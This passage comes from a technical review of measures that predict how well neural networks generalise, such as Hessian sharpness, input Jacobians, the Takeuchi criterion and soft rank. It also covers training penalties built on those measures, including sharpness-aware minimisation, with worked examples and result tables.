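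Jiang and colleagues reduce this problem by stopping every network at the same training loss. Cheng and colleagues use a limit of 0.01, which is a weaker control because losses below it can still differ by large factors.

Confidence can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the two-class network $abx$ has one training example, at $x=1$, and its output there rises from 1 to 10 because $a$ and $b$ increase equally. The Hessian trace, scaled to the size of the weights, falls from 0.39 to 0.009. On a misclassified new example, whose output changes from $-1$ to $-10$, the loss rises from 1.3 to 10. The more confident network therefore looks flatter but has a larger generalisation gap in cross-entropy.

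With noise half the size of each weight, the average rise in training loss goes from about 0.05 to more than 0.08, because the noise sometimes reverses the sign of the output and a confident mistake adds a lot to the loss. The rise in loss under large noise therefore ranks these two networks correctly.

The same example is a reason for caution about the output norm, because Cheng and colleagues define the generalisation gap as test loss minus training loss. Scaling up all the outputs increases the loss on mistakes but doesn't change the predicted classes, so a measure of output size can predict the gap in cross-entropy without predicting the error rate.

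### When does a sharp loss mean a large input Jacobian?

Researchers have been interested in the input Jacobian as a predictor of generalisation since at least 1992. In a large 2018 study, Novak and colleagues found that networks with smaller input Jacobians tended to generalise better. Jiang and colleagues point out that the study covered only correlations, and only for a few measures.

MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey (2023), in *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*, argue that flatness helps only when it comes with a small input Jacobian. Their starting point is the parameter Jacobian $J$. By the chain rule,

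$$JJ^\top=\sum_{l=1}^m J_{\mathrm{out}\leftarrow l+1}\,D_lD_l^\top\,J_{\mathrm{out}\leftarrow l+1}^\top,$$

where $D_l$ is the derivative of layer $l$'s output with respect to its own weights, and $J_{\mathrm{out}\leftarrow l+1}$ is the interlayer Jacobian of everything after that layer. Weighted by the curvature of the loss in the outputs, this matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian. Large interlayer Jacobians therefore tend to produce both a sharp loss and a large input Jacobian.

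MacDonald and colleagues present the link as a working assumption that holds under certain conditions, not as a theorem. The formula shows three ways the assumption can fail.

The curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs can vanish. In a ResNet18 trained with cross-entropy and no weight decay, the largest Hessian eigenvalue fell almost to zero, while the input Jacobian and the generalisation gap stayed relatively large. Adding weight decay led to sharper minima and smaller generalisation gaps.

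Second, $D_l$ depends on the size of the layer's input. In the two-weight network with $w=(2,3)$ and $x=1$, the input Jacobian is 6 and the trace is 26. If we halve the input and double $w_1$, the output is still 6. The input Jacobian doubles to 12, but the parameter Jacobian becomes $(1.5,2)$ and the trace falls to 12.5. MacDonald and colleagues saw the same effect in three-layer networks on CIFAR-10, where shrinking the inputs made the Jacobian grow more during training and the largest Hessian eigenvalue grow less.

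Third, the Jacobian of the first layer is missing from the formula, because no weights come before it. They fitted eight points with four-layer networks from two kinds of starting weights, one leading to a wiggly curve and the other to a smooth one. The numbers are averages over ten runs:

| Activation | Fit | Input Jacobian norm | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | First-layer weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
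| ReLU | wiggly | 122 | 14,211 | 9.6 |
| ReLU | smooth | 43 | 9,922 | 9.6 |
| Gaussian | wiggly | 327 | 13,518 | 9.1 |
| Gaussian | smooth | 84 | 18,354 | 0.6 |

The smooth fit is the flatter one with ReLU activations but the sharper one with Gaussian activations. MacDonald and colleagues think the tiny first layer forces the later layers to have larger Jacobians, which raise the curvature. This explanation is tentative because the results varied widely between runs.

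They also prove a bound for networks that fit their training outputs exactly. If $f^*$ is the true function, with Lipschitz constant $L^*$, then with high probability

$$\mathbb E_D\|f_w(x)-f^*(x)\|\le r_n\Big(L^*+\max_i\big(\|J_x(x_i)\|_{\mathrm{op}}+V_i\big)\Big).$$

Here $J_x(x_i)$ is the input Jacobian at training point $x_i$, every possible input lies within distance $r_n$ of a training point, and $V_i$ is the most that the input Jacobian can vary within distance $r_n$ of $x_i$. $V_i$ accounts for the zigzag network, whose Jacobian is zero at the training points but large between them, but it can't be measured at the training points alone.

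The distance $r_n$ also shrinks very slowly, like $(\ln n/n)^{1/d}$ for data with $d$ intrinsic dimensions. For 50,000 examples spread evenly over a 20-dimensional unit cube, MacDonald and colleagues' formula gives $r_n\approx3.2$ at 95% confidence. Every point in the cube is within about 2.2 of the centre, so a single example there would cover the cube with a smaller distance. They did not evaluate the bound on real data.

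In the paper's plots for ResNet18 and VGG11 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the measured input Jacobian followed the generalisation gap more closely than the largest Hessian eigenvalue did.

### The Takeuchi criterion

The Takeuchi information criterion, a formula from classical statistics dating from 1976, combines curvature with the variation of gradients between examples. We can derive it for a single weight. Let $w^*$ be the minimum of the population loss, $h$ the curvature there, and $c$ the variance of the loss gradient between examples. The average gradient $g$ on $n$ training examples is not exactly zero at $w^*$, but has variance $c/n$. Training follows it to about $w^*-g/h$. This lowers the training loss by $g^2/2h$ and raises the population loss by the same amount, so the average gap is $c/(nh)$. With many weights, it becomes

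$$\mathbb E[L_D(w)-L_S(w)]\approx\frac1n\operatorname{tr}\big(CH^{-1}\big),$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the gradients and $H$ is the population Hessian, both at $w^*$.

With one parameter, the generalisation gap is roughly $c/(hn)$, where $c$ is the gradient noise, $h$ is the curvature and $n$ is the sample size. For a given amount of gradient noise, a sharper minimum generalises better, because sampling noise moves the weights less. But gradient noise and curvature often grow together in practice. If we estimate the mean of a Gaussian by maximum likelihood, $c=h=1$ when the standard deviation is 1, and $c=h=100$ when it is 0.1. The gap is $1/n$ in both cases, although the Hessian trace is 100 times larger in the second. Rescaling a weight also multiplies $c$ and $h$ by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

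Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, adapt the criterion to networks with weight decay. If the predicted probabilities are well calibrated and the errors are uncorrelated with the network's derivatives, $C$ equals $H$. For a weight-decay coefficient $\lambda$, the gap is then at most about $1/n$ times the soft rank

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(H(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\big)=\sum_j\frac{h_j}{h_j+\lambda}.$$

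Each direction with curvature far above $\lambda$ adds about 1 to the soft rank, however sharp it is, and each direction with curvature far below $\lambda$ adds almost nothing. With $\lambda=0.01$, ten directions of curvature 10 have a soft rank of about 10, while 100,000 directions of curvature 0.001 have a soft rank of about 9,100, although the trace is 100 in both cases. Dividing by 50,000 examples gives predicted gaps of 0.0002 and 0.18.

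In 2020, Thomas and colleagues proposed a version that takes less computation. According to Shoham and colleagues, Thomas's group observed that $C$ is roughly proportional to $H$ in trained classifiers, and estimated the gap from $\operatorname{tr}C/\operatorname{tr}H$. If $C=\alpha H$ and $H$ has $r$ non-zero eigenvalues, the criterion gives $\alpha r/n$, but the trace ratio is only $\alpha$. Shoham and colleagues found that the trace ratio severely underestimated the gap because it lacks the factor $r$.

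The trace ratio is also very hard to estimate from training data. It behaves like the squared error of the predicted probabilities divided by their uncertainty. For a two-class network that makes every prediction with 99% confidence, the ratio is about 0.01 on the training data if all the predictions there are correct, but about 5 on new data if 5% of them are wrong. The soft rank does not depend on the labels in this way, so Shoham and colleagues use it alone when they have only training data.

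They trained three small architectures on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and varied the amount of data, weight decay, batch size and learning rate. In place of the Hessian they used the Fisher information matrix, which for cross-entropy equals the Gauss–Newton part. The correlations with the gap were:

| Measure on the training data | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 |
| Log-determinant with weight decay | 0.82 |
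| Soft rank, diagonal entries only | 0.68 |
| Trace | 0.28 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 |

The advantage over the trace is large, but these scores pool all the networks. The formula for the soft rank includes $\lambda$, and a smaller $\lambda$ both raises the soft rank and usually widens the generalisation gap. Some of the correlation may therefore come from weight decay, much as the depth-only measure benefited from depth. Testing one hyperparameter at a time would show how much of it does.

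Weight decay also matters for the log-determinant, because without the weight-decay term $\lambda$, eigenvalues close to zero dominate the determinant. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports correlations between $-0.20$ and $-0.61$ for the log-determinant of the plain Hessian in six tasks. It also proposes another summary of the eigenvalues and reports that, for ResNets and a vision transformer, this summary correlates with generalisation more strongly than other sharpness measures.

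### Which changes the measures can follow

The effect of training-set size on generalisation is the easiest to predict. Dziugaite and colleagues found that most measures reliably track this effect, although the spectral-norm bounds that Nagarajan and Kolter tested grew with more data.

In the same study, norm-based measures best predicted generalisation when the learning rate varied. In the experiments by MacDonald and colleagues, larger learning rates mostly reduced the largest Hessian eigenvalue, the input Jacobian and the generalisation gap together. The CLIP results show that this pattern can reverse when a pretrained model is fine-tuned and tested on unfamiliar data.

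When batch size changes, these measures do not always move with the generalisation gap. At the lower learning rates, MacDonald and colleagues found that larger batches usually raised the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, the input Jacobian and the gap. At the highest rate, larger batches lowered ResNet18's input Jacobian while its gap grew, but this did not happen with VGG11. They suggest that ResNet18's Jacobian varied more between training points in these runs, so its values at the training points underestimated the true Lipschitz constant. Measures that add up gradient noise over the whole run can also mispredict the effect of batch size, as Wang and Mao's bound did.

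No measure in Dziugaite and colleagues' study reliably predicted how generalisation changes with width and depth, though some PAC-Bayes measures predicted this correctly in a large share of the environments. The derandomised bounds that Lemire Paquin and colleagues tested also did not reliably predict the effect of width.

*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017), which Cheng and colleagues cite on label noise, compared networks trained on true and random labels. Sharpness and the weight norm together explained the differences in generalisation, but sharpness alone did not. Jiang and colleagues warn that random labels change the dataset artificially, so success on this test may not carry over to ordinary training.

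The accuracy of comparisons between architectures depends heavily on which measure is paired with large noise. Cheng and colleagues pooled four kinds of CIFAR-10 network and looked at the pairs of networks that both measures ranked the same way. The shared ranking was wrong for 2.1% of these pairs when the second measure was the output norm, and for 29.9% when it was the weight norm.

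## Does reducing them during training improve test accuracy?

A larger learning rate might lower both the Hessian trace and the test error, even if the trace has no effect on the error. To test for an effect, one can add a penalty on the trace to the training loss, keep the other settings fixed, and see whether the test error falls. Andriushchenko and colleagues found no reliable correlation between sharpness and generalisation, but note that lowering sharpness during training can still help.

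A penalty that improves test accuracy doesn't confirm the bound that inspired it, because the bound may remain vacuous. The penalty usually contains only part of the bound, and it can help for reasons unrelated to the proof. For instance, a penalty on Jacobians discourages large outputs and therefore overconfidence. Label smoothing also limits confidence, by setting the correct class's target probability slightly below 100%. It can improve accuracy without penalising any derivatives.

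### A penalty from the Jensen-gap bound

Lemire Paquin and colleagues turned the derivative terms of their Jensen-gap theorem into a penalty. On a subset of $B'$ images from the current batch, it is

$$\mathrm{JH}(w)=\sqrt{\beta^2\,\widehat{\mathcal J}(w)^2+\Lambda^2\,\widehat{\mathcal H}(w)},$$

$$\widehat{\mathcal J}(w)=\frac1{B'}\sum_{i=1}^{B'}\|J_i(w)\|_F^2,\qquad\widehat{\mathcal H}(w)=\frac1{B'}\sum_{i=1}^{B'}\sum_c\|H_{i,c}(w)\|_F^2.$$

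Here $J_i$ is the parameter Jacobian at image $i$, $H_{i,c}$ is the Hessian of output $c$, and $\beta$ and $\Lambda$ are the smoothness and Lipschitz constants of the loss with respect to the outputs. The theorem takes a supremum over all weights in a ball, but the penalty uses only the current weights, so reducing the penalty does not necessarily reduce the bound.

Making a network more confident can lower the Hessian trace under cross-entropy, but it doesn't lower this penalty. In the two-class network $abx$ at $x=1$, raising $a=b$ from 1 to $\sqrt{10}$ reduces the trace almost to zero but, with $\beta=\Lambda=1$, raises $\mathrm{JH}$ from 2.4 to 20. One could also compute the penalty on unlabelled images.

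Batch normalisation makes it less clear which weights to use when computing the derivatives. If the penalty uses derivatives with respect to the original weights, training could reduce it by enlarging those weights, which shrinks the derivatives but leaves the function almost unchanged.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues avoid this by folding batch normalisation into the preceding layer. Suppose a unit has incoming weights $W$ and bias $b$, its sum has mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ over the batch, and batch normalisation then applies a learned scale $a$ and shift $s$. The two steps together are the same as one layer with effective weights and bias

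$$W_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{a}{\sqrt{v+\varepsilon}}\,W,\qquad b_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{a\,(b-\mu)}{\sqrt{v+\varepsilon}}+s,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They compute $\mathrm{JH}$ with respect to the effective weights but still train the original ones, taking into account that $\mu$ and $v$ depend on them.

They tested the penalty on CIFAR-10 with a network of six convolutional and two fully connected layers. For each batch size, they tuned the learning rate without the penalty, then kept it fixed and tuned only the penalty's coefficient. These are the results for a batch size of 4,096 and 160 passes through the data, with standard deviations over three random seeds:

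| Images used for the penalty | Random vectors | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none (baseline) | – | 78.84 ± 0.21% |
| 50 | 1 | 81.19 ± 0.43% |
| 50 | 4 | 81.46 ± 0.46% |
| 50 | 16 | 81.40 ± 0.18% |
| 256 | 4 | 81.68 ± 0.37% |
| 1,024 | 4 | 81.73 ± 0.11% |

The gain of 2.4 to 2.9 points is much larger than the variation between seeds, and one random vector is enough to get most of it.

Another experiment compared penalties computed with respect to four sets of weights. The penalty improved test accuracy meaningfully when computed with respect to the effective weights or the weights divided by their layer's norm. It didn't when computed with respect to the original weights, with or without batch normalisation's learned scales and shifts. This fits the explanation above, because enlarging the original weights changes neither the effective weights nor the normalised ones.

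On clean labels, the baseline lost accuracy faster than the penalised network as batches grew. When Lemire Paquin and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with random wrong ones, the penalty improved accuracy more than it had on clean labels. At a batch size of 4,096, the penalised network did unusually well after only 40 passes through the noisy data. They suspect that stopping early kept it from fitting the wrong labels.

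The penalty clearly helped this network, but the network is small, and 82% accuracy is low for CIFAR-10. The baseline used plain cross-entropy, so the experiment doesn't show whether a simpler method such as label smoothing would have helped as much.

### Penalising Jacobians and increasing the all-layer margin

Wei and Ma tested a simpler penalty inspired by their bound with interlayer Jacobians. If $\gamma(x)$ is the margin and $z_i$ a hidden layer, they add

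$$\lambda\sum_i\big\|\nabla_{z_i}\gamma(x)\big\|^2$$

to the loss, but include only terms of at least 0.1. The margin is a single number, so its derivative with respect to a hidden layer is a vector and one backward pass computes it for all layers.

The penalty was tested on a 16-layer WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 in three set-ups that usually hurt generalisation. With a low learning rate, it reduced the test error from 5.98% to 5.46%. Without data augmentation (random changes to the training images), it reduced the error from 10.44% to 8.25%. With batch normalisation replaced by layer normalisation, which normalises across the units of one example instead of across the batch, it reduced the error from 6.20% to 5.57%. The standard set-up without the penalty had an error of 4.43%, lower than all three penalised results. The penalty recovered part of the accuracy that the weaker set-ups had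 lost, but these results don't show that it improves a well-tuned network.

For the all-layer margin, Wei and Ma did improve the standard set-up. At each step, their method finds a small disturbance of the hidden layers that raises the loss, then updates the weights to reduce the loss of the disturbed network. They use a single gradient step of size $\eta=0.01$ to find the disturbance. To first order, this is the same as training on

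$$\ell+\frac\eta2\sum_j\|z_j\|^2\,\|\nabla_{z_j}\ell\|^2.$$

Since $\nabla_{z_j}\ell$ contains the Jacobian of the later layers, the method penalises large hidden layers and large interlayer Jacobians, which also appear in the bound. However, the penalty almost vanishes on examples the network classifies with high confidence.

The table gives validation errors for a 28-layer WideResNet:

| Data | Ordinary training | All-layer margin training |
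|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.82% | 3.00% |
| CIFAR-10, no augmentation | 8.28% | 6.47% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% random labels | 8.17% | 6.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.85% | 17.78% |
| CIFAR-100, no augmentation | 30.04% | 24.67% |

Each value is the lowest validation error reached during a single run, so both columns are optimistic and don't show the variation between runs. The improvement still appears in every row, and also for a 16-layer version. Dropout, which disturbs hidden layers by randomly switching off units, didn't give the same improvement, which suggests that the choice of disturbance matters.

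### Penalising the Hessian trace

Liu, Yu and Lin (2022), in *Regularizing Deep Neural Networks with Stochastic Estimators of Hessian Trace*, add $\lambda\operatorname{tr}H$ to the training loss and estimate the trace with random ±1 vectors. A faster version uses only a small random subset of the weights at each step. The penalty comes from a bound that contains an average Hessian trace but covers only linear models. They extend the idea to deep networks without proof, by treating each layer as linear apart from its activation.

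For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the full penalty raised test accuracy from 94.00% to 95.59%, averaged over five runs. The fast version reached 95.37% to 95.49%, about the same as the 95.39% from Mixup, which trains on blends of two images. A penalty on the input Jacobian lowered accuracy to 89.23%, but this comparison is uneven because Liu and colleagues fixed that penalty's coefficient at 0.01 and chose the coefficient of their own penalty from a grid.

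On CIFAR-100, the fast version of Liu and colleagues' penalty raised the accuracy of a 28-layer WideResNet from 74.61% to 80.31%. Label smoothing, which uses no second derivatives, achieved most of that gain, reaching 79.38%. The baseline also seems weak, since Wei and Ma's ordinary training of the same architecture reached 81.15% (an error of 18.85%), higher than the penalised result.

The gains were smaller for language models. For an LSTM, an older type of language network, the penalty lowered test perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) from 95.65 to 94.86, compared with 95.03 for label smoothing. *A Deeper Look at the Hessian Eigenspectrum of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) had already proposed a layer-by-layer trace penalty, which, according to Liu and colleagues, improved CIFAR-10 accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

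A trace penalty can also fall without the loss becoming flatter, because negative eigenvalues reduce the trace. Liu and colleagues regard weaker stability as an advantage because it may help training leave poor minima. If they are right, the accuracy gain could come partly from better optimisation rather than from a flatter final network.

### Limiting the distance from pretrained weights

Ju and colleagues used their Hessian-based bound to develop a fine-tuning method for noisy labels. If a training step takes a layer beyond a fixed distance from its pretrained weights, the method moves it back to that distance. It does not penalise the Hessian. It also corrects the loss for the estimated rate of wrong labels. For example, with two classes and 20% of labels flipped, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the loss for the observed label minus 0.33 times the loss for the other label. Averaged over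 the random flips, this equals the loss for the true label.

One study fine-tuned ResNet-18 to classify sketches after making 60% of the labels random. Its method averaged 70.0% accuracy over ten seeds, compared with 53.8% for early stopping and 64.7% for the best of the other methods. With the language model RoBERTa on sentence pairs with 40% label noise, the method reached 72.6%, compared with 68.5% for the best alternative.

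The distance limit accounts for most of the improvement. On six image tasks with automatically generated labels, average accuracy was 61.2% with early stopping, 65.2% with only the corrected loss, 68.1% with only the distance limit and 68.8% with both.

Ju and colleagues also report that the Hessian measure in their bound was more than six times smaller with their method than with other fine-tuning methods. But this measure is proportional to the distance from the pretrained weights, so reducing that distance to a sixth would have the same effect even if the curvature stayed the same. The experiment therefore supports limiting the distance more than it supports reducing curvature.

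### Sharpness-aware minimisation

The best-known method for finding flat minima is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced. It tries to solve

$$\min_w\max_{\|u\|\le\rho}L_S(w+u).$$

Each step first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and then uses that gradient to update the original weights.

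The measure of curvature that SAM lowers depends on the batch size. Suppose a network with one output almost fits its data under squared loss, and each batch contains one example. The loss gradient then points along the parameter Jacobian $J_i$ or against it, and the curvature in that direction is $2\|J_i\|^2$. A step of length $\rho$ in the gradient direction therefore raises the loss by about $\rho^2\|J_i\|^2$. The average increase over the examples is about $\rho^2/2$ times the Hessian trace, so SAM penalises the trace. When each batch contains the full dataset, theory suggests that SAM lowers the largest eigenvalue instead.

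### When the flattest networks fail

Wen, Li and Ma (*Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, 2023) calculated which networks have the smallest possible Hessian trace in a small problem. Each input is a list of $d$ random signs, and the label is the product of the first two. The network has one hidden ReLU layer, and the loss is squared error.

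For networks that fit the training data and have biases in the hidden layer, they found a lower limit on the trace. At one example, let $h$ be the vector of active hidden units and $v$ their output weights. Adding a constant input of 1 for the biases gives the input a norm of $\sqrt{d+1}$. The squared parameter Jacobian is then

$$(d+1)\|v\|^2+\|h\|^2\ge2\sqrt{d+1}\,|v^\top h|=2\sqrt{d+1},$$

because the output $v^\top h$ equals the label, which is $\pm1$. The trace is twice the average of this, so for $d=30$ it is at least 22.3.

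Two different networks reach this minimum. The first has four hidden units, one for each combination of the first two signs, and classifies every input correctly. The second has a separate hidden unit for each training example. The inner product of an input with training example $x_i$ is 30 if the two are equal and at most 28 otherwise, so a bias of $-29$ makes the unit active only at $x_i$. This network fits 100 training examples but outputs 0 on the other billion or so possible inputs.

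So neither the trace nor the average squared parameter Jacobian can distinguish the two networks. Networks without biases cannot memorise in this way, because a unit that is inactive at $x$ is active at $-x$ unless its weighted sum is exactly zero. Wen and colleagues prove that the flattest networks without biases generalise once $n$ is somewhat larger than $d$.

They then trained networks with SAM on 100 examples with $d=30$, using one example per batch:

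| Hidden layer | Do all the flattest networks generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | yes | yes |
| Biases | no | no |
| Simplified batch normalisation | yes, for suitable training sets | yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | no | yes |

In the network with biases, SAM reached a much smaller trace than gradient descent with weight decay but generalised much worse. The same happened with a smooth activation. This is direct evidence that reducing the trace can harm generalisation.

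With layer normalisation, a memorising network is again among the flattest, yet SAM found a network that generalises almost perfectly. It still did so when Wen and colleagues fixed the norm of the first layer so that training couldn't lower the trace by enlarging those weights. The memorising network has an equally small trace, so the small trace can't explain this success, and the path that SAM takes through the weights must also matter. These are small artificial problems, but they show that an accuracy gain from SAM need not come from flatness alone.

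### Language models

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested SAM on language models with 20 million to 1 billion weights. The models with up to 150 million weights used SAM throughout pretraining, and their loss on held-out text was similar to or slightly worse than that of models trained with AdamW, a standard optimiser. One likely reason is that language models usually see most of their training text only once, which leaves little generalisation gap to reduce.

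SAM's benefit appeared when the weights changed after the initial training. Watts and colleagues fine-tuned models with 60 million weights on computer code and measured how much their loss on the original kind of text increased. At the same fine-tuning loss, the increase was 0.1 for the SAM model and 0.5 for the AdamW model. Adding Gaussian noise to the weights also harmed the SAM models less.

The largest model was trained with SAM only during a final stage of 50 billion tokens, after ordinary pretraining on 4 trillion. Its average benchmark score was 42.9 with SAM and 43.2 without it. The drop in scores from later fine-tuning was 22% to 35% smaller with SAM on three datasets, but SAM gave no such benefit on a fourth dataset, about music. The drop in performance from rounding the weights to 4 bits was 40% smaller with SAM.

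Watts and colleagues tested whether curvature explains this by measuring it along the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights. SAM lowered this curvature, and half the curvature times the squared distance the weights moved usually overestimated the rise in loss. Reducing curvature therefore made the models more robust to changes in their weights, as the second-order expansion predicts, but did not make them better at predicting new text.

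### Computing costs

SAM needs two gradients per training step, so it roughly doubles the computation. All-layer margin training with one disturbance step also needs two. Using SAM only for the last tenth of training adds about 10%, and for the billion-weight model the extra computation was only about 1% of all pretraining. Watts and colleagues found that a higher peak learning rate or a shorter final decay of the learning rate also made models more robust, with no extra computation per step.

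Training with Liu and colleagues' fast trace penalty takes 1.2 to 1.3 times as long as ordinary training. Their full version is much slower and improves CIFAR-10 accuracy by only another 0.1 to 0.2 points.

Computing the Jacobian–Hessian penalty on 50 images with four random vectors each requires second and third derivatives for 200 image–vector pairs at every training step. This adds little computation for a training batch of 4,096 images, but could more than double the computation for a batch of 256. Using 1,024 images for the penalty requires 4,096 pairs and raised accuracy by only 0.3 points over using 50, which is within the variation between seeds.

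Liu and colleagues gave the baseline and the penalised network the same number of passes through the data, as did Lemire Paquin and colleagues, so the penalised network used more computation. In most of Lemire Paquin and colleagues' experiments, longer training also improved the baseline. The gains could therefore be smaller if both networks used the same amount of computation.
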